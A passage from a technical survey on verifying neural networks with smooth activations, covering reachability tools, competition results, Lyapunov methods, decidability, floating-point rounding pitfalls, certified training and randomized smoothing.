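The error interval of a Taylor model still follows the rules of interval arithmetic. In the loop with one tanh neuron, an error of ±0.00009 in x enters the next step twice, through x and through 0.5 · tanh(x), and the two contributions add up instead of cancelling. The error therefore grows by a factor of almost 1.5 per step, or about 3,000 over 20 steps.

*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) reduces this growth with two techniques, preconditioning and shrink wrapping. It no longer uses differential equations for the network, but computes a Taylor model of each neuron from the derivatives of sigmoid or tanh. Preconditioning rotates the coordinates before each layer so that the set of possible values lines up better with the axes, which weakens the wrapping effect. When the error interval exceeds 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the total range, shrink wrapping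 replaces the Taylor model with one that has no error interval. The resulting set is slightly too large, but all of it is now described by the polynomial, where terms can cancel.

Verisig 2.0 took 61 minutes on one processor core to verify a model racing car steered by a tanh network with 21 laser distance measurements as input and two layers of 64 neurons. The original Verisig took more than 14 hours. On Mountain Car with 200 neurons per layer, Verisig 2.0 took 72 minutes on one core, and the original found no proof.

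POLAR-Express, by Wang and colleagues, represents each layer's error interval as a symbol. It multiplies the symbol by the weights and slopes of later layers and replaces it with the numerical interval only at the end. If we treat the error e in the loop the same way, the next step turns it into e - 0.5 · 0.93e, where 0.93 is roughly the slope of tanh there. This nearly halves the error instead of increasing it by almost half. The drawback is that the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

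POLAR-Express also computes a Taylor polynomial and a Bernstein polynomial for each smooth activation. The Bernstein polynomial uses the function's values at evenly spaced points. The program substitutes the neuron's input into both polynomials and keeps the one with the smaller resulting error. As with straight lines, the closest approximation of a single neuron is not always the best choice for the network.

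Wang and colleagues ran both tools on a computer with six cores:

| Plant | Network | Steps | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR-Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16, sigmoid with tanh output | 150 | 70 s | 3 s |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20, tanh | 50 | 1,980 s | 3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 64, tanh | 120 | unknown | 46 s |

The hardest plant was a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with 12 state variables, controlled by a sigmoid network of three layers with 64 neurons each. POLAR-Express took about nine minutes on it, while Verisig 2.0 ran for five hours and failed during the first step. POLAR-Express was the only one of the seven tools to settle all 29 pairs of plant and network.

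### The competition of 2026

Newer tools combine Taylor models with other methods. CROWN-Reach, from the team behind α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the network's output and uses Flow\* for the plant. Unlike the combination that settled only two pairs, it passes the linear bounds to Flow\* as functions, so each command remains a function of the state. If the enclosure is too wide, CROWN-Reach splits the set of starting states. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the noise variables.

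*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition for tools that verify neural controllers. Four tools took part, but Verisig and POLAR-Express did not. The table shows three tools' times on the benchmarks with sigmoid or tanh in the hidden layers. In the TORA benchmark, the controller steadies a cart on a spring by turning a weight.

| Plant | Hidden layers | State variables | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
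|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3 × 20, sigmoid | 4 | 10 | 5 s | 7 s | 0.1 s |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 6 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Docking | 2 × 256, tanh | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour for the quadrotor because it split the starting states into 1,024 parts. Its proof is still useful as a check on other tools' results. In their 2023 tests, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's sets for a quadrotor did not contain all simulated trajectories, so that result was unsound.

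The size of the starting set can matter more than the size of the network. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property when the starting positions and velocities were within 0.4 of zero, but it succeeded when they were within 0.004. In the docking problem, it succeeded once the range of starting velocities was halved. The version of the docking problem that POLAR-Express solved in 2023 had a smaller network, but also a much smaller starting set, in which each position coordinate varied by 2 units instead of 36 and the velocity was fixed.

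Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on docking to the nonlinear specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. Frequent control steps also make verification harder. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. CORA solved it only with each starting range shrunk to 40% of its width.

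The result can also depend on how the loop is modelled. Most controllers measure the state at fixed times and hold each command until the next measurement. The fourth tool, immrax, instead models the network as reacting continuously. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property, while immrax found a violation. These results don't contradict each other, because the tools analysed different systems.

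None of the networks in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The set of solved problems was almost the same as in 2025.

### One condition instead of many steps

Following the loop step by step covers only a limited time. A Lyapunov function can prove a property for all time with a single condition on the states. For the loop with one tanh neuron, V(x) = x² is such a function. One step changes it by

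(x - 0.5 · tanh(x))² - x² = -tanh(x) · (x - 0.25 · tanh(x)).

For positive x, both factors after the minus sign are positive, because tanh(x) is smaller than x, and for negative x both are negative. So V decreases in every step unless x is already 0. This proves that x never moves further from 0 than it started, and that it approaches 0 from any starting point. The proof doesn't need to carry an enclosure from one step to the next, so no error can build up.

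A barrier function works in a similar way, but it only has to show that the system never enters an unsafe state. If differential equations describe the plant, the condition constrains how fast the function changes as the system moves, which is the function's slope multiplied by the velocity of the state. If the function is a neural network, the verifier must bound its slope, the plant's equations and the product of the two.

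The drawback is that someone first has to find a suitable function. If the check fails, the controller may still be safe, and a different function might prove it. The condition must also hold throughout a region of states that is often much larger than the starting sets in the competition. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification "the main challenge" in training neural Lyapunov functions. It proposes tighter bounds based on second and third derivatives, and proves the condition up to a chosen accuracy δ outside a small excluded set.

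Both dReal and linear bounds can check these conditions. In the comparison described earlier, Vertovec and colleagues found that linear bounds were hundreds of times faster on networks with two layers of 64 neurons. They used tanh because it consistently gave the largest regions in which suitable control can keep the system safe.

Both methods must still handle the tie at the resting state and the small margins around it. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses a mathematical estimate to cover the states close to rest and dReal or α,β-CROWN to check the others. The solver does not have to check that the function is positive everywhere except at rest, because the network's design guarantees it.

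*Hyperlyve* builds the Lyapunov function from ReLU neurons, so the function's slope is constant on each piece and the verifier needs linear bounds only for the plant's equations.

### What is decidable when time is unlimited?

If the number of steps is fixed and the plant's formulas contain only arithmetic and exp, the whole loop is one long query with exp, which is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The same holds for Mountain Car, whose formula also contains a cosine, because the car's position stays between -1.2 and 0.6 and the result of Macintyre and Wilkie covers cosine on a bounded interval. Plants with differential equations are harder, because their solutions often have no such formula.

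Without a limit on the number of steps, reachability is undecidable, whether or not the theory of the real numbers with exp is decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that some plants are complex enough to make the problem undecidable even without a controller. Adding a tanh network whose weights are all zero would not change this.

Schilling and Zimmermann's own proof is for ReLU controllers. The plant uses the network's command as the next state, and the network simulates a simple computer with two counters. The state holds the current line of the program and the values of the two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction. For example, the network computes ReLU(c - 1) to lower a counter c by one without going below zero. The loop reaches the program's last line exactly when the program halts, and whether such a program halts is undecidable. The proof needs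 only one starting state and six hidden layers.

This proof does not carry over directly to tanh, because tanh can't copy a counter exactly. But Joe Kilian and Hava Siegelmann showed in 1996 that recurrent networks with a rescaled tanh can also simulate any computer program.

A partial algorithm exists for ReLU controllers if the plant is simple enough, for instance one that follows one of finitely many linear rules in each step. The algorithm checks whether the loop can reach the target after one step, then after two, and so on. It eventually stops if the target is reachable and runs forever otherwise. For tanh controllers, even the check for a given number of steps is a query with exp, which no known algorithm is guaranteed to settle.

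## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the program that runs?

A property proved over the real numbers can be false of the program that runs. Over the reals, tanh(x) is below 1 for every x. But a computer stores only a limited number of digits, so it rounds tanh(x) to exactly 1 once x is large enough. This happens from x ≈ 19.1 in double precision (64-bit) and from x ≈ 9.0 in single precision (32-bit), the default in common machine learning libraries. A program whose network ends in a tanh neuron can therefore output 1 if that neuron's weighted sum gets this large, even though the mathematical network's output is always below 1.

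The example network has the same problem. Over the reals, y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x) is positive for every x > 0. At x = 10 it is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, but in single precision both neurons' outputs round to 1, so the program returns 0.

Rounding is harmless for the original specification, y ≤ 0.5 with x between 0 and 1. The margin is about 0.2, and the program's output is off by less than a millionth if the library's tanh is accurate to within a few units in the last digit. Rounding could make the program violate a proved specification when the margin is tiny or when large numbers cancel inside the network.

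### Finitely many inputs

Verification of the program is decidable whatever the answer to Tarski's question, because the program has only finitely many possible inputs and one could try them all.

The example network has a single input, so a computer can run it on every single-precision number between 0 and 1, of which there are about 1.07 billion. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses exhaustive checks to find which textbook properties of activation functions survive rounding. Of 57 properties, 44 hold in single precision. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), fails one of the others. It should never decrease as x grows, but the program returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at x ≈ 15.000003.

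Checking every input is impossible in practice for images, as with the grids described earlier. With 28 by 28 pixels and 256 brightness levels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Even if each pixel may change by at most one level, up to 3⁷⁸⁴ remain, or about 10³⁷⁴.

### Quantized networks

Many devices run quantized networks, which replace floating-point numbers with short whole numbers, often of 8 bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) studies networks in which each neuron computes a weighted sum, drops its last binary digits, and limits the result to a fixed range. A sum of 15 that loses two binary digits becomes 3 instead of 3.75. Such errors are much larger than single-precision rounding errors, so a proof about the real-valued network implies little about its quantized version.

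Quantization removes the exponential function. An 8-bit tanh is a table with 256 entries, and a verifier can treat it like any other finite table.

But Henzinger and colleagues proved that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying ReLU networks over the reals. The specifications in the theorem use only equality and bitwise "and", "or" and "not".

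The proof relies on numbers with extremely many bits. It encodes logic puzzles that alternate between "for every" and "there is", and stores a complete truth table in a single number with 2ᵏ bits. The network's description is still short, because writing down the width 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits. If every number has 8 bits, a counterexample is short and easy to check, so the problem is back in NP. The theorem therefore doesn't show that verifying ordinary 8-bit networks is harder than verifying ReLU networks over the reals.

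Marco Sälzer, François Schwarzentruber and Nicolas Troquard proved in 2025 that verifying quantized graph neural networks is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is also enough in that case.

### When the verifier rounds

Verifiers usually calculate in floating point too, so their own bounds can be wrong. The lines drawn around the example network in an earlier section show how easily this happens. Rounded to four digits, the upper line was

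tanh(2x) ≤ 0.3416 + 0.8399x.

At x = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.76155, but tanh(1) is about 0.76159, so the inequality is false as written. The lower line, tanh(x) ≥ 0.7616x, also fails at x = 1, by about 0.000006.

Directed rounding prevents such errors by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Here it gives

tanh(2x) ≤ 0.3417 + 0.8400x and tanh(x) ≥ 0.7615x,

which are both correct for x between 0 and 1. The resulting bound on y is 0.4202, hardly worse than the 0.420 from before. A verifier can also avoid rounding altogether by calculating with fractions, but this is much slower.

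### When the network rounds

Directed rounding in the verifier gives a correct bound for the mathematical network, but the program may still behave differently because its result depends on details the mathematical description leaves out.

One such detail is the order of addition. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 10⁸ and -10⁸ in that order, in single precision. Near 10⁸, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so 1 + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, and subtracting 10⁸ leaves 0. If the program adds 10⁸ and -10⁸ first, they cancel and the result is 1. Graphics processors and optimised libraries often determine the order, and the file that stores the network need not specify it.

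The formula the program uses to compute the activation function also matters. For example, tanh(x) = (exp(2x) - 1)/(exp(2x) + 1) fails at x = 45 in single precision. The value exp(90) is too large to store, so the program treats it as infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity then gives "not a number", although tanh(45) is almost exactly 1. Comparisons such as y > 0.5 are false for "not a number", so a simple test for violations would not detect the error.

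Library functions avoid this mistake, but their results can differ in the last digits. Manino and colleagues point out that the floating-point standard IEEE 754 calls for correctly rounded results from functions like exp, while the 1999 C standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation. So the same C program can give different outputs with two versions of the library.

### Attacks through rounding

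Researchers have built attacks on both weak points. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) targeted the verifier's arithmetic. They crafted networks whose actual robustness is very different from what a complete verifier computes, and used them to hide a backdoor, a trigger that changes the network's behaviour. Tiny changes to the weights were enough to defeat this particular attack.

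Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks without changing their weights. They adjusted the brightness of images of digits and objects to find ones that a complete verifier certified as robust. They then found small changes within the tolerance that changed the predicted class in standard implementations of the network. They also found counterexamples to results from the incomplete verifier CROWN, but only for specially constructed networks.

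The attacked images were not from the original test data, because their brightness had been adjusted. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later gave counterexamples to robustness guarantees for unaltered test images.

Szász et al. (2025) showed that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and still be wrong about the deployed one. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) use the same argument to motivate *TorchLean*. Szász et al. built networks that detect the order or precision of the program's operations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested missed this. The neuron that adds 1, 10⁸ and -10⁸ could serve as such a detector. A verifier that adds the large numbers first gets exactly 1, with no rounding error for directed rounding to catch. If the deployed program gets 0, later neurons can use the difference to change the predicted class.

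### How much does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can defeat even a formally verified tool. The tool comes from Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, who proved their code correct with the program verifier Dafny. It handles fully connected ReLU networks and uses a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the winning class and a rival. It certifies an image for changes of size up to ε if

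gap > L · ε.

The tool calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but its proof also assumes that the network makes none.

Murray found false certificates on all three networks from Tobler et al.'s tests, but only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual tolerances, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found none. The search can miss counterexamples, but most images passed the check by a margin far larger than the possible rounding error.

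The result changed when Murray sabotaged the networks. On the digit network, Murray added 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. Over the reals this changes almost nothing. In single precision, numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences that the later subtraction cannot restore. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the tolerance that the program classified differently. On a sabotaged network for colour photographs, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

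Murray's remedy is to require the gap to cover both L · ε and the network's largest rounding error on any input within the tolerance. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and, on most of the test networks, rejected few valid ones.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments used a separate Python program that has no such proof. The theory assumes that computing the activation function introduces no rounding error. This is true of ReLU, which returns either its input or zero, but not of sigmoid or tanh, so the theory doesn't cover them. Including them would require a proven bound on the error of each library function.

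### Verifying networks as C programs

Software verifiers can analyse the network's actual code, including its rounding. For *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) collected 607 properties of neural network code written in C. They found that existing tools performed poorly on both the mathematical library and the larger networks.

The 2025 version has 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues knew the right answer for nearly every program in advance, either by construction or from exhaustive checks or confirmed counterexamples. They gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program:

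| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Overall, 11% of the results were correct, 3% were wrong and 86% were missing. Most of the wrong results were false alarms, and only PeSCo's ten were false proofs, in which the tool declared a faulty program safe.

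Functions such as exp and tanh caused many of the false alarms. CBMC often assumes that a call to the math library can return any number, or any number in a plausible range, and then reports violations that the real function could never cause. On the 57 programs about activation functions, it was right 23 times and wrong 33 times.

Supplying the C code of an actual library helped some tools and harmed others. With the MUSL library, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, but PeSCo's rose from 10 to 45 and CPAChecker's from 0 to 17.

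Network size is the other obstacle. CBMC solved 80 of 296 programs with networks trained for control tasks, and the other seven tools solved none, even though these networks have only two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

Benchmarks with known answers can also reveal mistakes unrelated to rounding. The 2023 version of ESBMC gives 295 wrong verdicts on the 912 programs, 210 of them false proofs. Its developers traced the surge in false proofs to a bug in the implementation of one algorithm, which they noticed only when the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gives no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solves more programs but gives ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version gives none but solves only 114.

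### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Neural network verifiers have ordinary bugs too. A false proof is hard to notice if nobody knows a counterexample, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of properties that each have a planted counterexample. Any tool that claims to prove one of these properties must be wrong. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen points and classify nearby inputs correctly, then kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, including two with tanh and two with sigmoid.

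Three of the four verifiers they tested made such claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a library that mishandled average pooling, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages. The library assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues reported it.

The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which reported as proved all ten false properties of one tanh network and nearly all those of two vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in the connection to an outside optimisation program, but the exact cause remained unknown. The 2024 version made no such errors on tanh. None of the tools made a false claim about the sigmoid networks, but these contain only 11 hidden counterexamples, so the test is weak.

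The 2025 competition for neural network verifiers included a version of this benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, that version used only ReLU networks, so it could not reveal errors like Marabou's on tanh.

### How the competition treats rounding

Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance. As with δ-complete solvers, one tool could then prove a property while another found such a counterexample to it, and both answers counted as correct.

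Under the new rule, described by Ladner and colleagues, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. The rule makes the results reproducible, but it does not settle borderline cases over the reals, because that program rounds too.

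In the competition's 2026 main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for the verifier nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955. These counts don't separate false proofs from claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof for a much simpler program to check. A counterexample is enough to prove a violation. To prove that a property holds, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) uses a tree that shows how the verifier split the query into cases and why each case is impossible.

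Each reason is a combination of contradictory linear conditions. In the ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, one case has x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ = y, and a violation requires y < x₁. Adding these three conditions gives 0 < 0. The proof lists the multipliers, here all equal to one, and the checker only has to do the addition. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the sum will not give a contradiction and the check will fail.

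Verifiers also deduce tighter bounds on neurons. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the proof records each deduction as a lemma, with the bound it started from and the bound it produced. The complete proof can be very long. A method that always produced short proofs for properties that hold would show that NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

The checker might itself contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore presents one written in Imandra, a system for both writing programs and proving theorems about them. It uses exact numbers instead of floating point, but its rules for splitting and for lemmas are specific to ReLU.

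A similar proof for a tanh network would also have to show that each line lies above or below the curve. Checking this requires guaranteed bounds on exp, so adding linear conditions is not enough. dReal can produce such proofs, but only for small networks.

TorchLean, the framework by George and colleagues, is meant for a wider range of networks. It defines a network once in the proof assistant Lean and uses that definition to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates from outside verifiers such as CROWN. The definition can use exact real numbers or 32-bit floating point. For functions such as exp, TorchLean can take guaranteed bounds from outside high-precision arithmetic libraries. Networks can also run on graphics processors, but the proofs don't cover the code that does this.

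## When is it better to change the network or ask for a weaker guarantee?

When a verifier cannot settle a query about a sigmoid or tanh network, changing the network or accepting a weaker guarantee may help. Users can replace the activation function with a piecewise-linear one, or train the network in a way that can make simple bounds much tighter. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee applies to a modified version of that classifier and has a small probability of being wrong.

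### Replacing the curve after training

Straight pieces can replace tanh in a trained network if the proof accounts for the error. Suppose we approximate the curve with chords of width 0.25. A chord of width h differs from the curve by at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, which is about 0.770 for tanh. The error per neuron is therefore less than 0.0061.

The output of the example network, y = tanh(2x) - tanh(x) with x between 0 and 1, then changes by at most 0.0122, so proving that the new network's output is at most 0.487 proves that the original's is at most 0.5. The new network's graph has corners only at x = 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1, so checking these nine points gives its exact maximum, about 0.2997. The original therefore never exceeds 0.312. Halving the width is enough to prove a limit of 0.305.

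A ReLU verifier can handle the new network. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a function made of k connected straight pieces equals a constant plus a weighted sum of k ReLU neurons. The example has eight pieces for tanh(2x) and four for tanh(x), so it becomes a network of 12 ReLU neurons. The query can also include each neuron's error as an unknown number between fixed limits. Solvers such as Marabou accept this directly, while CROWN would need changes to its code.

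In a deep network, later layers can magnify the errors. Let e be the largest error of a single replacement, and S the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron. Since the slope of tanh is at most 1, the error after L layers is at most

e · (1 + S + S² + … + Sᴸ⁻¹).

For S = 10 and five layers, this is 11,111 times e. With e = 0.0061, the bound is about 68, which is useless for neurons whose outputs lie between -1 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 82 times as many pieces per neuron. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016) proves a similar bound for polynomial replacements, where the error allowed per neuron also shrinks exponentially with depth.

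The true error is often much smaller than the bound, because the bound assumes the steepest slope everywhere and ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights. Schwartz and colleagues therefore use the bound only to decide which neurons should get more pieces. On networks with up to 22,000 parameters and a separately learned activation function for each unit, this gave narrower output bounds than dividing the pieces equally. However, these output bounds are not strictly proven, because the program samples each function at 1,000 points and ignores the error between them.

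According to Schwartz and colleagues, a piecewise linear function with up to five pieces approximates sigmoid or tanh well. *Physics Informed Piecewise Linear Neural Networks for Process Optimization* (2023) found that, in an optimisation problem from process engineering, five pieces came closer than three to the result with exact tanh and took slightly more computing time. But n neurons with five pieces each have up to 5ⁿ patterns, compared with up to 2ⁿ in a ReLU network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that using several segments per bound would drastically reduce the size of network a verifier can handle.

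### Training with straight pieces from the start

If the network has straight pieces from the start, there is no replacement error. Hard tanh is -1 for z below -1, equal to z between -1 and 1, and 1 above that. Two ReLU neurons can express it:

hardtanh(z) = ReLU(z + 1) - ReLU(z - 1) - 1.

Verification is therefore decidable and in NP, as for ReLU. It is also NP-hard, because hard tanh can imitate ReLU on any range with an upper limit M:

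ReLU(z) = M/2 · (hardtanh(2z/M - 1) + 1) for z ≤ M.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) gives bounding rules for hard tanh and the similar hard sigmoid.

Swapping the activation without retraining can change a network's behaviour considerably. With hard tanh, the example's output is x up to x = 0.5 and 1 - x after that, so its maximum rises from 0.3003 to exactly 0.5. This equals the original limit, but exact arithmetic still settles whether the network meets it, because only two straight pieces need checking.

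The evidence is mixed on whether a network with straight pieces, such as a ReLU network, performs worse than one with smooth activations. Much of it comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on the most harmful small input changes that an attack can find. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) describes earlier findings that smooth activations, especially SiLU, improve robustness at about the same accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also got its best results on CIFAR-10 with SiLU, but found no reliable advantage for smooth activations in general and concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice". These experiments measured resistance to attacks, which does not show how much a verifier could prove.

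### Polynomial activations

With an activation such as z², every query is a statement about polynomials, so Tarski's algorithm can decide it, though few people rely on this. Squares can express products, so such networks can evaluate any system of polynomial equations. Verifying them is therefore as hard as deciding whether such a system has a real solution, which is probably harder than verifying ReLU networks.

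Polynomials also make poor activations in deep networks. Values can grow or shrink very quickly as they pass through the layers. For example, squaring 1.1 ten times in a row gives about 2 × 10⁴², while doing the same to 0.9 gives about 10⁻⁴⁷. A fixed-depth network with polynomial activations is also itself a polynomial of limited degree, so adding neurons cannot bring it arbitrarily close to every continuous function.

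*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) presents a verifier for polynomial networks that uses bounds on the output's second derivatives. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) treats robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. It measures the difficulty of computing this distance by the number of complex critical points the distance has. If the boundary between two classes is an ellipse, there are generally four, and the distance to the nearest real one is the largest safe tolerance. More complicated boundaries can have many more critical points.

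### Training for verifiability

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. At each step, the program computes interval bounds on the network's outputs for a box of inputs around a training example, and adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within these bounds gives the correct class. Adversarial training trains only on the worst input an attack finds, so it can miss worse ones.

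Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine the two. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. It then trains a second network of the same design to match the teacher's predictions while keeping its interval bounds narrow. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer ReLU network, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier:

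| Training | Largest change per colour value | Correct without changes | Correct under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The "about 0%" means that α,β-CROWN proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be as high as a quarter, but the contrast with AD-CERT is still large.

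Certified training reduces accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports that the same network design classifies 91.3% of images correctly with ordinary training. It also reports that tighter bounds do not always train better networks. For changes of up to 8/255, training with intervals led to proofs for 35.3% of images, compared with 32.6% for training with straight-line bounds. For changes of up to 2/255, straight-line bounds did slightly better. A common explanation is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes training harder.

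Interval bounds also work for sigmoid and tanh, so the same training is possible with these activations. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) applied this training to SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU, although the aim was to improve resistance to attacks.

The method also works with polynomial activations. *BernBRS* (2026) uses interval bounds to train image classifiers that have them. For some networks, it raises the tolerance during training whenever it can certify at least 80% of 2,000 test images. Because test images guide the training, results on them may be too optimistic.

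Developers can also design the activation and layers to keep the Lipschitz constant small, so that the gap between the two highest outputs certifies a useful tolerance. One such network, SortNet, does not use ReLU. Its proved share for changes of up to 8/255 is 40.4%, higher than AD-CERT's, but for 2/255 its share is only 56.9%. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with a billion parameters and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

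### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works whether or not the network contains exponentials. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) run the network on many noisy copies of an input and return the class it predicts most often. The noise added to each input value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

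Suppose the network picks class A with probability at least p under this noise, where p is greater than ½. Then the smoothed classifier picks A for every input within the Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ from the opening section. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If the most likely rival class has probability at most q, a larger radius may be possible: σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) - Φ⁻¹(q)).

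The proof looks for the network that is easiest to fool among all those that pick A with probability p. In this network, a flat boundary at right angles to the change separates A from the other classes. Moving the input by a distance d lowers the probability of A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - d/σ).

In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to ½. For any other network with the same p, the probability after a change of the same size is at least as high.

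A program cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from random samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was too large. If the lower bound is not above ½, the program gives no certificate. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 samples to the same class, the lower bound is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

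The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. A network could misclassify an image but classify almost all noisy copies of it correctly, and the smoothed classifier would still get a certificate. Users therefore have to run the smoothed classifier to benefit from the guarantee, and each prediction requires many runs of the network. With 100 runs, Cohen and colleagues' predictions on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds each, but the program returned no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 runs, that fell to 1%.

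Certified accuracy has risen since 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, first remove most of the noise with an image-generating model, and train the classifier to cope with the mistakes this model makes. The table shows the share of ImageNet images with a correct and certified prediction:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
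|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer results come from 100 images, so each could be off by up to ten percentage points. The classifier has 87 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the transformers in the verification competition, and the model that removes the noise has another 552 million. A radius of 1 allows one colour value to change by its full range, or 1,000 values to change by 8/255 each.

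*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical drawbacks of randomized smoothing. Certifying an input typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, and the network usually needs training on noisy inputs, which can lower its accuracy. The paper's method is up to 494 times faster on small devices, but it treats most of the network as linear near the input and samples from an approximate distribution, so its certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

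### Which option suits which system?

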